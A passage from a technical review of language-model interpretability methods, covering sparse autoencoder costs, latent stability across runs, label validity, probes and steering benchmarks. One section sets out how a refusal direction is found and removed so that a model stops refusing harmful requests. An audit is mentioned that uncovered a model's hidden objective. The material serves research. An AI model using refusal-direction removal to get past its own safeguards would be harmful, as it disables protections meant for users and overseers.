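| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | 16,000 to 1 million |
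| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | 16,000 to 256,000 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | 32,000 to 80,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 chat models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 or 65,000 |

He and colleagues at Alibaba trained the last of these on 14 Nvidia H20 chips, using 5 to 9 billion tokens of public educational web text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they have so far released only SAEs for the residual stream of the first nine layers. By the formula, training one SAE with 65,536 latents for the smallest model takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, eight times as many as in the Gemma example. That model has 28 layers, each with three places where an SAE can read activations.

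The two Qwen suites, both from 2026, also differ in what they could have learned. Qwen-Scope covers mainly base models and was trained on unreleased text. The Qwen3-Instruct suite covers the chat models but was trained on web pages. A much smaller Qwen experiment in 2024 used that same combination and missed the refusal direction. Users who download an SAE don't have to train one, but they can't choose the text it was trained on.

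Using a downloaded SAE takes little compute. Its encoder uses 2 × d × m operations per token, which in the Gemma example is less than a tenth of what the full language model uses.

### How much text is enough

If SAEs could learn from less text, running the language model and training the SAE would both take less compute. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026). They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M. The full runs used 500 million tokens. For the smaller runs of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, they kept a random 1, 5 or 10 percent of the activations each time they refilled the buffer.

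Reconstruction was only slightly worse with much less training data. The score is how much of the language model's predictive ability survives when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, on a scale where 1 means all of it and 0 is what remains after replacing the activations with zeros. One ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents scored 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million.

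That scale is lenient because, as Gao and colleagues point out, setting a layer to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Their largest dictionary scored 98.2 percent on the same kind of scale, yet it reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The ReLU SAE also had an easy task because it used about 1,300 latents per token, far more than usual.

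More data mostly didn't improve results on the other standard tests. Finding a known concept in a single latent worked about equally well with every amount of data. Absorption was often slightly less common with less data. With more data, scores for automatic labels rose in some settings and fell in others, as did the results of experiments that edited a concept by changing latents. By these measures, a researcher could use 90 to 99 percent fewer activations with little effect on the results.

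Comparing the latents themselves gives a different result. Ghosh and colleagues paired the latents of a small-budget SAE one-to-one with those of the 500-million-token SAE, choosing the pairs that made the directions most similar overall. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. A latent has a consistent counterpart if its partner is the same in both pairings, and a strict match if both cosines are also at least 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, the shares were as follows.

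| SAE | Training tokens | Consistent counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Without a strict match, a latent and its counterpart can respond to unrelated content. One ReLU latent in the 5-million-token dictionary responded to medical topics, especially cancer, while its counterpart in the full dictionary responded to mathematical expressions and snippets of code, even though their average cosine was between 0.4 and 0.6. In a pair with an average cosine above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

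The full dictionary is only a reference, and it may be wrong too. Dictionaries also differ between training runs on identical data, so a perfect match is unrealistic. Ghosh and colleagues don't show how well two 500-million-token runs would match each other. The agreement might also be inflated, because the two runs they compare may have started from the same random weights. In two of their three example pairs, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be very unlikely.

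As a dataset grows, the dictionary an SAE learns from a fixed fraction of it provably approaches the one it would learn from the full dataset. The proof requires that training find the best possible dictionary and that this dictionary be unique, neither of which is guaranteed in practice.

The choice of activations mattered as well as their number. Instead of sampling at random, Ghosh and colleagues picked activations as far as possible from those already chosen. This gave better label scores in 79 percent of comparisons but worse reconstruction. At the smallest budget, the chosen activations were 29 percent longer on average than those in the full stream, so these SAEs learned from an unusual sample.

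For a rough reconstruction or a latent for a common concept, 25 or 50 million tokens may well be enough. Cutting the number of tokens looks risky for rare concepts. A concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens occurs about 5,000 times in 500 million tokens but only 50 times in 5 million, and losing it would barely change average scores. The study also drew its small samples from a stream of 500 million tokens. A researcher who ran only 5 million tokens of text would save more compute but get activations from far fewer documents.

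### The price of a label

Before a model can label a latent, someone has to collect text that activates it. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, ran 392,802 prompts of 256 tokens each, or about 100 million tokens, for one Gemma Scope 2 dictionary. One pass covers every latent in the dictionary, so the compute per latent is small, but it yields few examples of rare latents. A latent active once in 12 million tokens, around the rarity limit of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, would have about eight examples in 100 million tokens.

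Each latent costs money to label. *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a forum post, describes an agent that reads examples that activate the latent strongly and weakly, forms a hypothesis, writes texts that should and shouldn't activate the latent, tries steering with it, then scores and revises the explanation. This cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent. A simpler pipeline, in which a model proposes several descriptions of a neuron and a small scoring model picks one, has cost about $0.05 per neuron.

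Labelling all 73,728 latents of the Gemma example would cost between $29,000 and $125,000 at the agent's prices. Training the SAE cost about $24, assuming an A100 rents for $2 an hour. Even at 5 cents each, the labels would cost more than a hundred times as much as the training. Labelling the 30 million latents in *Gemma Scope* with the agent would cost at least $11 million.

Cheap labels can be poor. For one latent in Gemma 3 12B, Neuronpedia lists the label "cost per", written by a small Gemini model. OpenAI's o4-mini described the same latent as responding to nouns, verbs and other content words rather than grammatical ones. A reader can't choose between the two labels without looking at the examples or paying for a better test.

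Checking whether a description wrongly covers text that doesn't activate the latent takes a lot of compute when GPT-4 has to predict every activation, so Gao and colleagues used an older method that writes each description as a pattern of tokens. The method takes a passage that activates the latent, cuts it down to the shortest ending that still activates it, and checks which of the remaining tokens it can replace with a wildcard. This takes far less compute than asking a large model, but a token pattern can't express an idea such as deception.

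Researchers can save money by labeling only the latents they come across in an investigation. If a hundred latents stand out on the texts they are studying, labeling them with the agent costs between $39 and $170.

### Searching for a steering vector

A contrastive vector needs no dictionary or label because the researcher names the concept at the start. Most of the work is choosing where to apply the vector. One pass over the examples yields a difference of averages for every layer and token position, and the researcher then has to test these candidates.

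He et al., following Arditi et al., describe a search for a refusal direction. For each candidate, they measure how often the model still refuses harmful requests when the direction is removed, how often it refuses harmless requests when the direction is added, and how much removing the direction changes the model's predictions on harmless requests. They choose the direction whose removal most reduces refusals, considering only candidates from the first 80 percent of the layers that cause some refusals when added and barely affect harmless answers when removed.

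Suppose there are 5 token positions and 22 layers to try, which makes 110 candidates. If each candidate goes through the three tests, with 32 prompts per test and 50 tokens per prompt, the search takes 528,000 tokens. Finding a good steering strength takes more runs. On Qwen3 models, He and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests rose with steering strength, peaked and then collapsed to almost zero, so testing only one strength could miss the effect.

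### Paying by the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes its own descriptions, but training and using it both take a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised explained variance from 38 to 71 percent. The chip-hours exclude the initial training and the summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for it. Explained variance grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain of the same size would require multiplying the number of steps by the same factor.

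Explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens of generated text. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this requires about 2.7 × 10¹³ operations, nearly 40,000 times what the encoder of an SAE with 65,536 latents would need. Explaining every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. In long transcripts, the investigator has to choose which tokens to read and may choose the wrong ones.

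An NLA also covers only one layer. In one audit, the output of an NLA trained just before the middle of the model mentioned the hidden objective investigators were looking for, but the output of one trained two thirds of the way through did not. An NLA does seem to work on different fine-tuned versions of the same model, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully. That would spread the data and compute used to train it over many audits.

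Researchers with a specific question can use PastLens, which often did about as well as starting from an NLA and took less compute. PastLens trains a model to read an activation and reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that came before it, then fine-tunes the model to answer questions about activations. In one test, however, some versions with the most training kept reproducing text instead of answering the question.

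Neurons need no additional training or labelled examples, as Shone and Dunlap point out, but they have to be described before anyone can search them by meaning. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons. If it cost the same to have an agent describe a neuron as an SAE latent, describing them all would cost between $180,000 and $780,000, and more if each neuron's positive and negative activations needed separate descriptions.

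Tigges and colleagues give no price for their agents' descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but they compared some results with a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so running the corpus through it takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, sixty times the compute used to train the Gemma SAE. Such a large corpus isn't essential for interpreting neurons, but rare activations are as hard to find in neurons as in latents.

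### When a dictionary pays for itself

Extracting a steering vector from 250 pairs of 100-token texts requires the model to process 50,000 tokens, a ten-thousandth of the 500 million used to train the Gemma SAE. Most behaviours in Braun's tests needed fewer than 250 pairs for a stable vector. At 250 pairs per concept, finding vectors for 10,000 concepts would take as much text as training the SAE.

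This count excludes the search for a layer and position, as well as the work of writing the pairs. Adding the search's 528,000 tokens from the example above brings each vector to about 578,000 tokens, and the SAE then breaks even at fewer than 900 concepts. A person who spends two minutes on each pair needs more than eight hours to write 250 of them, and a few days of this work would cost more than training the SAE. A language model can write the pairs for very little money, though someone should still check them for accidental differences.

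The count for the SAE is also incomplete, because it omits the resources needed to train the dictionary once the activations exist and the much greater resources needed to label it. It also depends on every concept the researcher wants having a usable latent, which is least likely for rare concepts.

A public SAE is already trained, and finding a latent in it may take very few examples. He et al. found candidates for their refusal latent using a single harmful request and a refusal. But they chose the layer by first computing a contrastive vector, which required sets of harmful and harmless requests.

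## How far the learned features can be trusted

An SAE always returns a dictionary, and a language model can write a plausible label for most of its latents, so a long list of labels is weak evidence that the network uses those features. For stronger evidence, researchers have retrained SAEs to see whether the same latents reappear, compared them with partly random SAEs, tested the labels on new text, and changed latents to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the labels.

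### Matching the latents of two runs

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. If a network has one true list of features and SAEs find it, runs with different seeds should end with the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed.

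Latents have no fixed order, so latent 500 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. The simplest way to compare the dictionaries is to pair each latent with its nearest neighbour, but several latents can then share a partner. Suppose latent A has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with latents X and Y in the other dictionary, and latent B has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1 with them. Both are closest to X. One-to-one matching pairs A with Y and B with X, because those similarities add up to 1.65, while pairing A with X and B with Y gives 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total for whole dictionaries.

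Paulo and Belrose matched latents twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both times. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared.

Some of the unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other run, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, had a poor label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. About 35 percent of the latents in an average dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

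"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" concludes that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses. The differences between runs are strong evidence that one run doesn't return a complete list. They are weaker evidence that no such list exists, because SAE training has many local optima, and each run might find a different part of the same list.

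### Different directions in the same region

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 to see how often individual latents reappear across runs. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent of latents were stable and 10 percent were unstable.

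This looks better than Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent, but the criterion ignores encoder directions and the dictionaries are much smaller. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap between runs falls as dictionaries grow.

Unstable latents were more often about spelling than stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their labels, compared with 11 percent for stable latents. A typical unstable latent responded to words that start with "Tro", and a typical stable one to the phrase "no longer". Unstable latents were also active less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens instead of 0.44 percent. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one when they compared the effects. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much more.

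The unstable directions differed between runs but lay in roughly the same region of activation space. This can happen when several features share a small subspace, such as a plane. Many different small sets of directions can reconstruct every point in a plane, so the seed can determine which set an SAE learns. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions of their own and 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 had about a one in four chance of reappearing.

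For such features, it may be better to look for the subspace than to list single directions. The evidence for this is less clear in GPT-2 than in the artificial case. By one measure, the unstable directions spread over about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones. Sixty percent is still a large share, and the difference may arise partly because there are far fewer unstable latents.

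The most important latents can also differ between training runs. In some models, a few activations are so large that up to 99.9 percent of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction is reconstructed from a different set of latents in each run. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. One dictionary explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only two thirds of the variance outside that direction.

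The weak effect of rare, unstable latents may also depend on the SAE design. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) found that in TopK SAEs, which Gerasimov and colleagues mainly used, frequently active latents were more likely than rarely active ones to have a causal effect, but that the reverse was true in three other designs.

A latent that reappears in every training run can still be misleading. Absorption lowers the training loss, so a "starts with S" latent that is inactive on "short" could well reappear with any random seed.

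### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of an SAE's performance comes from the directions it learns. They built three baselines in which part of the SAE stays random:

- The Frozen Decoder never changes the dictionary's random directions, so training can only adjust when each latent is active and how strongly.
- The Frozen Encoder never changes the random directions that detect features. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
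- The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts with random dictionary directions and lets each one turn, but only while its cosine with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on several standard tests. In the probing test, a classifier has to recognise a property such as sentiment from one or five latents. In the editing test, they copy some latent strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris", after which the model should place Paris in Japan but still state that people there speak French. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

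| Test | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder with random directions drawn to match the spread of real activations. The editing and interpretability scores come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, though the results section gives the interpretability score as 0.88.

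The gap between the editing scores is also larger than it looks. Each score is the average of how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is therefore barely better than no edit, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is a real improvement. At layer 19, the trained SAE scored only 0.51, so the test is weak evidence about any of the SAEs there.

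The Soft-Frozen Decoder matched the trained SAE on editing, but its directions are not very random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn 37 degrees from its random start, so the final direction can be 0.8 times the random one plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction learned in training. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 can contain a great deal of learned information.

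Korznikov and colleagues argue that keeping each latent within 37 degrees of its starting direction still prevents the dictionary from learning true features, because the chance that any of its 73,728 latents starts that close to a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match, but a latent could still have a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. When they tightened the limit to 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95), the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the one-latent probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These small drops make it less likely that partial matches explain the scores, but don't rule it out, because a learned component of 0.31 is still about 15 times what chance would give.

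The interpretability result has another explanation. A label describes when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder has a fully trained encoder. The Frozen Encoder is a harder test for labels, and only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7. The baselines show that good scores on these tests are weak evidence of true features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design report the three baselines alongside it.

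A different control trains the SAE normally, but on a language model with random weights. Heap and colleagues did this in 2025 with untrained transformers. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, labels for these SAEs scored about as well in several settings as labels for SAEs on trained models. This can happen because even an untrained transformer gives each token its own vector, so a latent can respond to one particular word and get an accurate label. Such a label correctly describes the text but isn't evidence of what a model has learned.

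Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with an untrained GPT-2 and again got high label scores, but far fewer latents reappeared between runs. Checking for reappearance therefore revealed a problem that the label scores did not show.

### Labels on new text

Labels are usually scored on new passages, but an average score can hide errors on weak activations. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini wrote each label from up to 15 of the passages that activated the latent most strongly. It then used the label to judge whether each of 100 other passages activated the latent. Fifty did, at varying strengths, and 50 did not. Suppose a label is right about all 50 inactive passages and the 25 strongest activations, but only 15 of the 25 weakest. It would score 0.90, the average for trained SAEs, despite missing 40 percent of the weaker activations. Scoring strong and weak activations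 separately would reveal these errors. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the labels of the four latents that Templeton and colleagues examined closely fit weak activations less well than strong ones.

Scores also vary a lot between dictionaries and tests. Paulo and Belrose scored the labels of their 32,768-latent SAEs on 100 active and 100 inactive passages per latent. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Latents that reappeared in more runs had better labels on average.

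A label can pass such tests and still name the wrong concept. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing latents on step-by-step solutions with latents on ordinary text. The solutions contain phrases such as "let us" and "therefore", so a latent that detects those words will look like a reasoning feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested this by inserting such words into text without reasoning, and by having a language model write counterexamples. Simple cues like these could explain most of the candidate features across many models, layers and datasets. Changing the candidates also had little effect on benchmark scores.

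Another version of the study, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026), points out that wording and reasoning often occur together, and that sparsity may lead a latent to capture only the simpler of the two. A latent that activates on "therefore" could be related to how the model reasons, but the label "reasoning" would still be wrong, because the latent could stay inactive on an argument that uses different words.

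*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests labels more strictly. A model writes new passages from a label, and the test checks whether they activate the latent, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons. *SAEExplainer* also scores how well the label describes the latent's effect on the output of the model being studied, which is needed because a label can be right about when a latent is active but wrong about its effect.

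### Whether behaviour follows the label

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret latents without any text. They apply the logit lens to a latent's decoder direction to list the tokens it promotes. One latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and similar words. Liu and Deng count a latent as semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models passed, though the share depends on the cutoffs.

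The method can also be applied to the encoder to find which input tokens activate a latent. In Llama-3.1-8B, many latents in early layers recognised particular input tokens, while those in late layers promoted particular output tokens. A latent may do neither and instead mainly affect attention in the next layer, by changing which earlier tokens the model draws on. A label that describes only tokens would miss this effect.

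Liu and Deng checked their predictions by removing latents from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For 100 semantic latents per layer, they measured how much removing each one changed the score of the latent's top token, and compared this with removing a non-semantic latent of similar size that was active at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic latents. So a latent's weights can predict its effect on a token, but the test covers only latents that clearly promote particular tokens, and only the prompt on which each was most active.

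A latent's effects are much less consistent across many prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed each latent in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's scores for all tokens changed each time. If a latent works like a steering vector, these changes should point in roughly the same direction. They tested three SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, starting with latents that help the model recall which country a city is in. About 10,600 of these latents were active in enough contexts to analyse, and only 25 had one consistent direction of effect. For about a fifth, the effects lay mostly within a few dimensions.

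Of 239 latents that were active when the model copied a word or applied a rule given in the prompt, only 3 had a consistent direction. This makes sense for copying, which has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. These latents still affected the model's performance. Removing nine of them together reduced accuracy on one task from 100 to 18 percent, while removing nine other latents that were similarly active left it at 94 percent on average.

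This is a strict standard because it compares changes over the whole vocabulary. A latent that always promoted "France" but had different side effects in each context could fail it. Hoang and colleagues also couldn't assign a clear pattern to many of the latents. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a well-labelled latent will have predictable effects when used to control the model.

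Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activations alone generally can't determine what an intervention will do. For example, two networks might have the same activations, with coordinates x and y, where y is zero on all natural text. If one network outputs x + 5y and the other outputs x − 5y, their outputs on that text are also identical, so no statistic computed from those activations and outputs can tell the networks apart. Yet increasing y raises the first network's output and lowers the second's. Steering can make this kind of change, moving activations in directions that never varied across the observed prompts.

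The slopes of the output with respect to the activations do distinguish the two networks, and a researcher with access to the weights can compute them. Guo and colleagues tested how well such slopes predict the effect of removing a latent, using four combinations of a language model and an SAE. When the removal had any effect, the slopes correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for a linear probe. The probes' low score may be partly because they read only the last token and so predict no change for a latent that is inactive there.

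A latent's activation can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with an example picked after the fact, in which Gemma-2-9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40, although this was a much smaller edit. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, the best latent in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was good at separating things the model knew from things it didn't, but steering with it did not help the model refuse at the right times.

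An intervention that changes the output can also be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, which a two-coordinate activation can illustrate. Suppose the first coordinate tracks a concept but no later layer uses it, while the second affects the output but is always zero on natural text. The activation is (1, 0) when the concept is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. A researcher tests the diagonal direction by copying the activation's component along it from the first case into the second. The result is (0.5, 0.5), so the second coordinate is no longer zero and the output changes. The researcher would conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction, but it never does on natural text. A researcher can also overlook a latent that the model does use, because removing it may change nothing if another part of the model can do the same job.

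### When full recovery is possible

Cui and colleagues found that SAEs generally can't recover all of the true features unless those features are extremely sparse, which suggests that better training alone would not fix these problems. Interference helps explain why sparsity matters so much. If k features are present at strength 1, with random directions in d dimensions, projecting the activation onto one feature's direction picks up interference of about √((k − 1)/d) from the others. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, this is 0.09 with 20 features present and 0.26 with 160. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, with 20 features present in 100 dimensions, it is 0.44, nearly half the typical strength of a real feature.

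But the theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to real SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that it covers an idealised SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights. Despite the interference, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of the features in that artificial data when the features were equally common.

Recovering features from artificial data can also depend on settings that nobody knows how to choose for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues review another experiment, with 128 true features, in which TopK recovered 98.4 percent of them when it kept 20 latents per activation and 23.4 percent when it kept 50. In a language model, the true number of features present on a token is unknown and probably varies from token to token.

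### Remedies and their measured gains

The simplest way to get more stable latents is to choose a different design. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2.

| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 3.4% | 62% |
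| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.8% | 52% |

The older ReLU design was by far the most stable, but its reconstructions were worse. In TopK SAEs, allowing fewer active latents also improved stability but made reconstruction somewhat worse. Longer training helped, but about 8 percent of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Pooling latents from several runs avoids most of this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. They then trained the new SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Its label score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, and its score for probing with one latent rose from 0.66 to 0.67. Scores fell slightly on two tests that edit concepts by removing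 latents, from 0.27 to 0.26 and from 0.11 to 0.09. Pooling also multiplies the compute needed for training, although a modest number of runs was enough. During the final training, some latents drifted back towards directions that reappear less often, so those directions are probably useful for reconstruction.

Delisle and Tan remove the first principal component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards, a method that applies only to models with very large activations. In those models, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. At the same sparsity, the reconstructions also did up to 44 percent less damage to the language model.

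A researcher with a single SAE can estimate which latents are unstable without training another. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with a classifier that uses six statistics from one run. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier scores the stable one higher about 87 percent of the time.

None of these remedies ensures that a latent has the effect its label suggests. To find latents that do affect the output, Guo and colleagues recommend choosing them by the gradient of the output with respect to each latent. On new prompts, removing latents chosen this way had larger effects than removing latents chosen by correlation or by a probe. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradients for every latent, whereas testing latents by removal takes a separate run of the model for each one.

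## Choosing a method for a known task or an open-ended investigation

A researcher who can name a concept and collect labelled examples of it rarely needs a learned dictionary of features. A probe or a difference between average activations usually detects the concept better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent does, and instructing the model in the prompt often changes its behaviour more than editing its activations does. SAEs and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, although methods that need fewer resources sometimes find the same problems.

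### Latents against ordinary probes

In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets to compare classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary ones, such as logistic regression on the raw activations. They focused on four difficult conditions: few labelled examples, one class much rarer than the other, some wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. They expected SAEs to help under these conditions because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

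SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones on some datasets, but a researcher can't tell in advance which. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared combinations of SAE and ordinary classifiers with combinations of ordinary classifiers alone. Adding SAEs brought no consistent improvement. The SAE latents also helped reveal faulty labels and accidental cues in the datasets, but simple methods without an SAE gave similar results.

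When labels are plentiful, a linear probe should match or beat a single SAE latent, because a latent is itself a linear classifier. It is active when wᵢ · h + bᵢ is above zero, and a probe could use the same direction and threshold. The best possible linear probe is therefore at least as accurate as the best single latent on the kind of text that supplied the labels. SAE training also chooses the latents' directions to reconstruct activations in general, before anyone names the concept.

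With very few labels, latents could have an advantage over linear probes. Suppose a researcher has 10 positive and 10 negative examples, and each latent unrelated to the concept is active on a random half of such texts. Each unrelated latent has about a one-in-a-million chance of classifying all 20 correctly, so a perfect score by luck is unlikely even among 16,384 latents. A linear probe on 2,304 dimensions can almost always separate 20 examples, however the researcher labels them, so its perfect score on those examples is not evidence that it has learned the concept. In practice, latents did not help much, probably because a penalty on large weights keeps probes from fitting too much noise and because many concepts have no single latent that classifies them well.

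### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on the safety task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team tested its classifiers on prompts similar to the training data and on prompts from other sources. Linear probes were nearly perfect on both. Classifiers using a single latent could not fit the training examples. Those using about 20 latents fit the training examples and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on prompts from other sources.

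SAEs specialised for chat data closed about half the gap, so unsuitable training text explains part of the failure. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded information about harmful intent.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains that the team had expected the opposite, namely that an interpretable classifier would be more robust and a sparse SAE probe would generalise better. It also mentions similarly poor results from using SAEs for unlearning (removing knowledge from a model).

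A language model could detect harmful requests by reading their text, without access to activations, but the probe needs far less computation. On activations with 3,584 dimensions, it takes about 7,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with a billion parameters takes about 2 billion. The assistant has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe can check every request with almost no extra computation.

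### Detection and steering in AxBench

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests detection and steering on the same concepts. They took the concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

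For steering, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2. An answer that uses the concept heavily but ignores the instruction scores zero, so a method can't score well by forcing the concept in regardless of the instruction. The table gives averages over two Gemma 2 models and two layers of each.

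| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference of averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.91 | not applicable |

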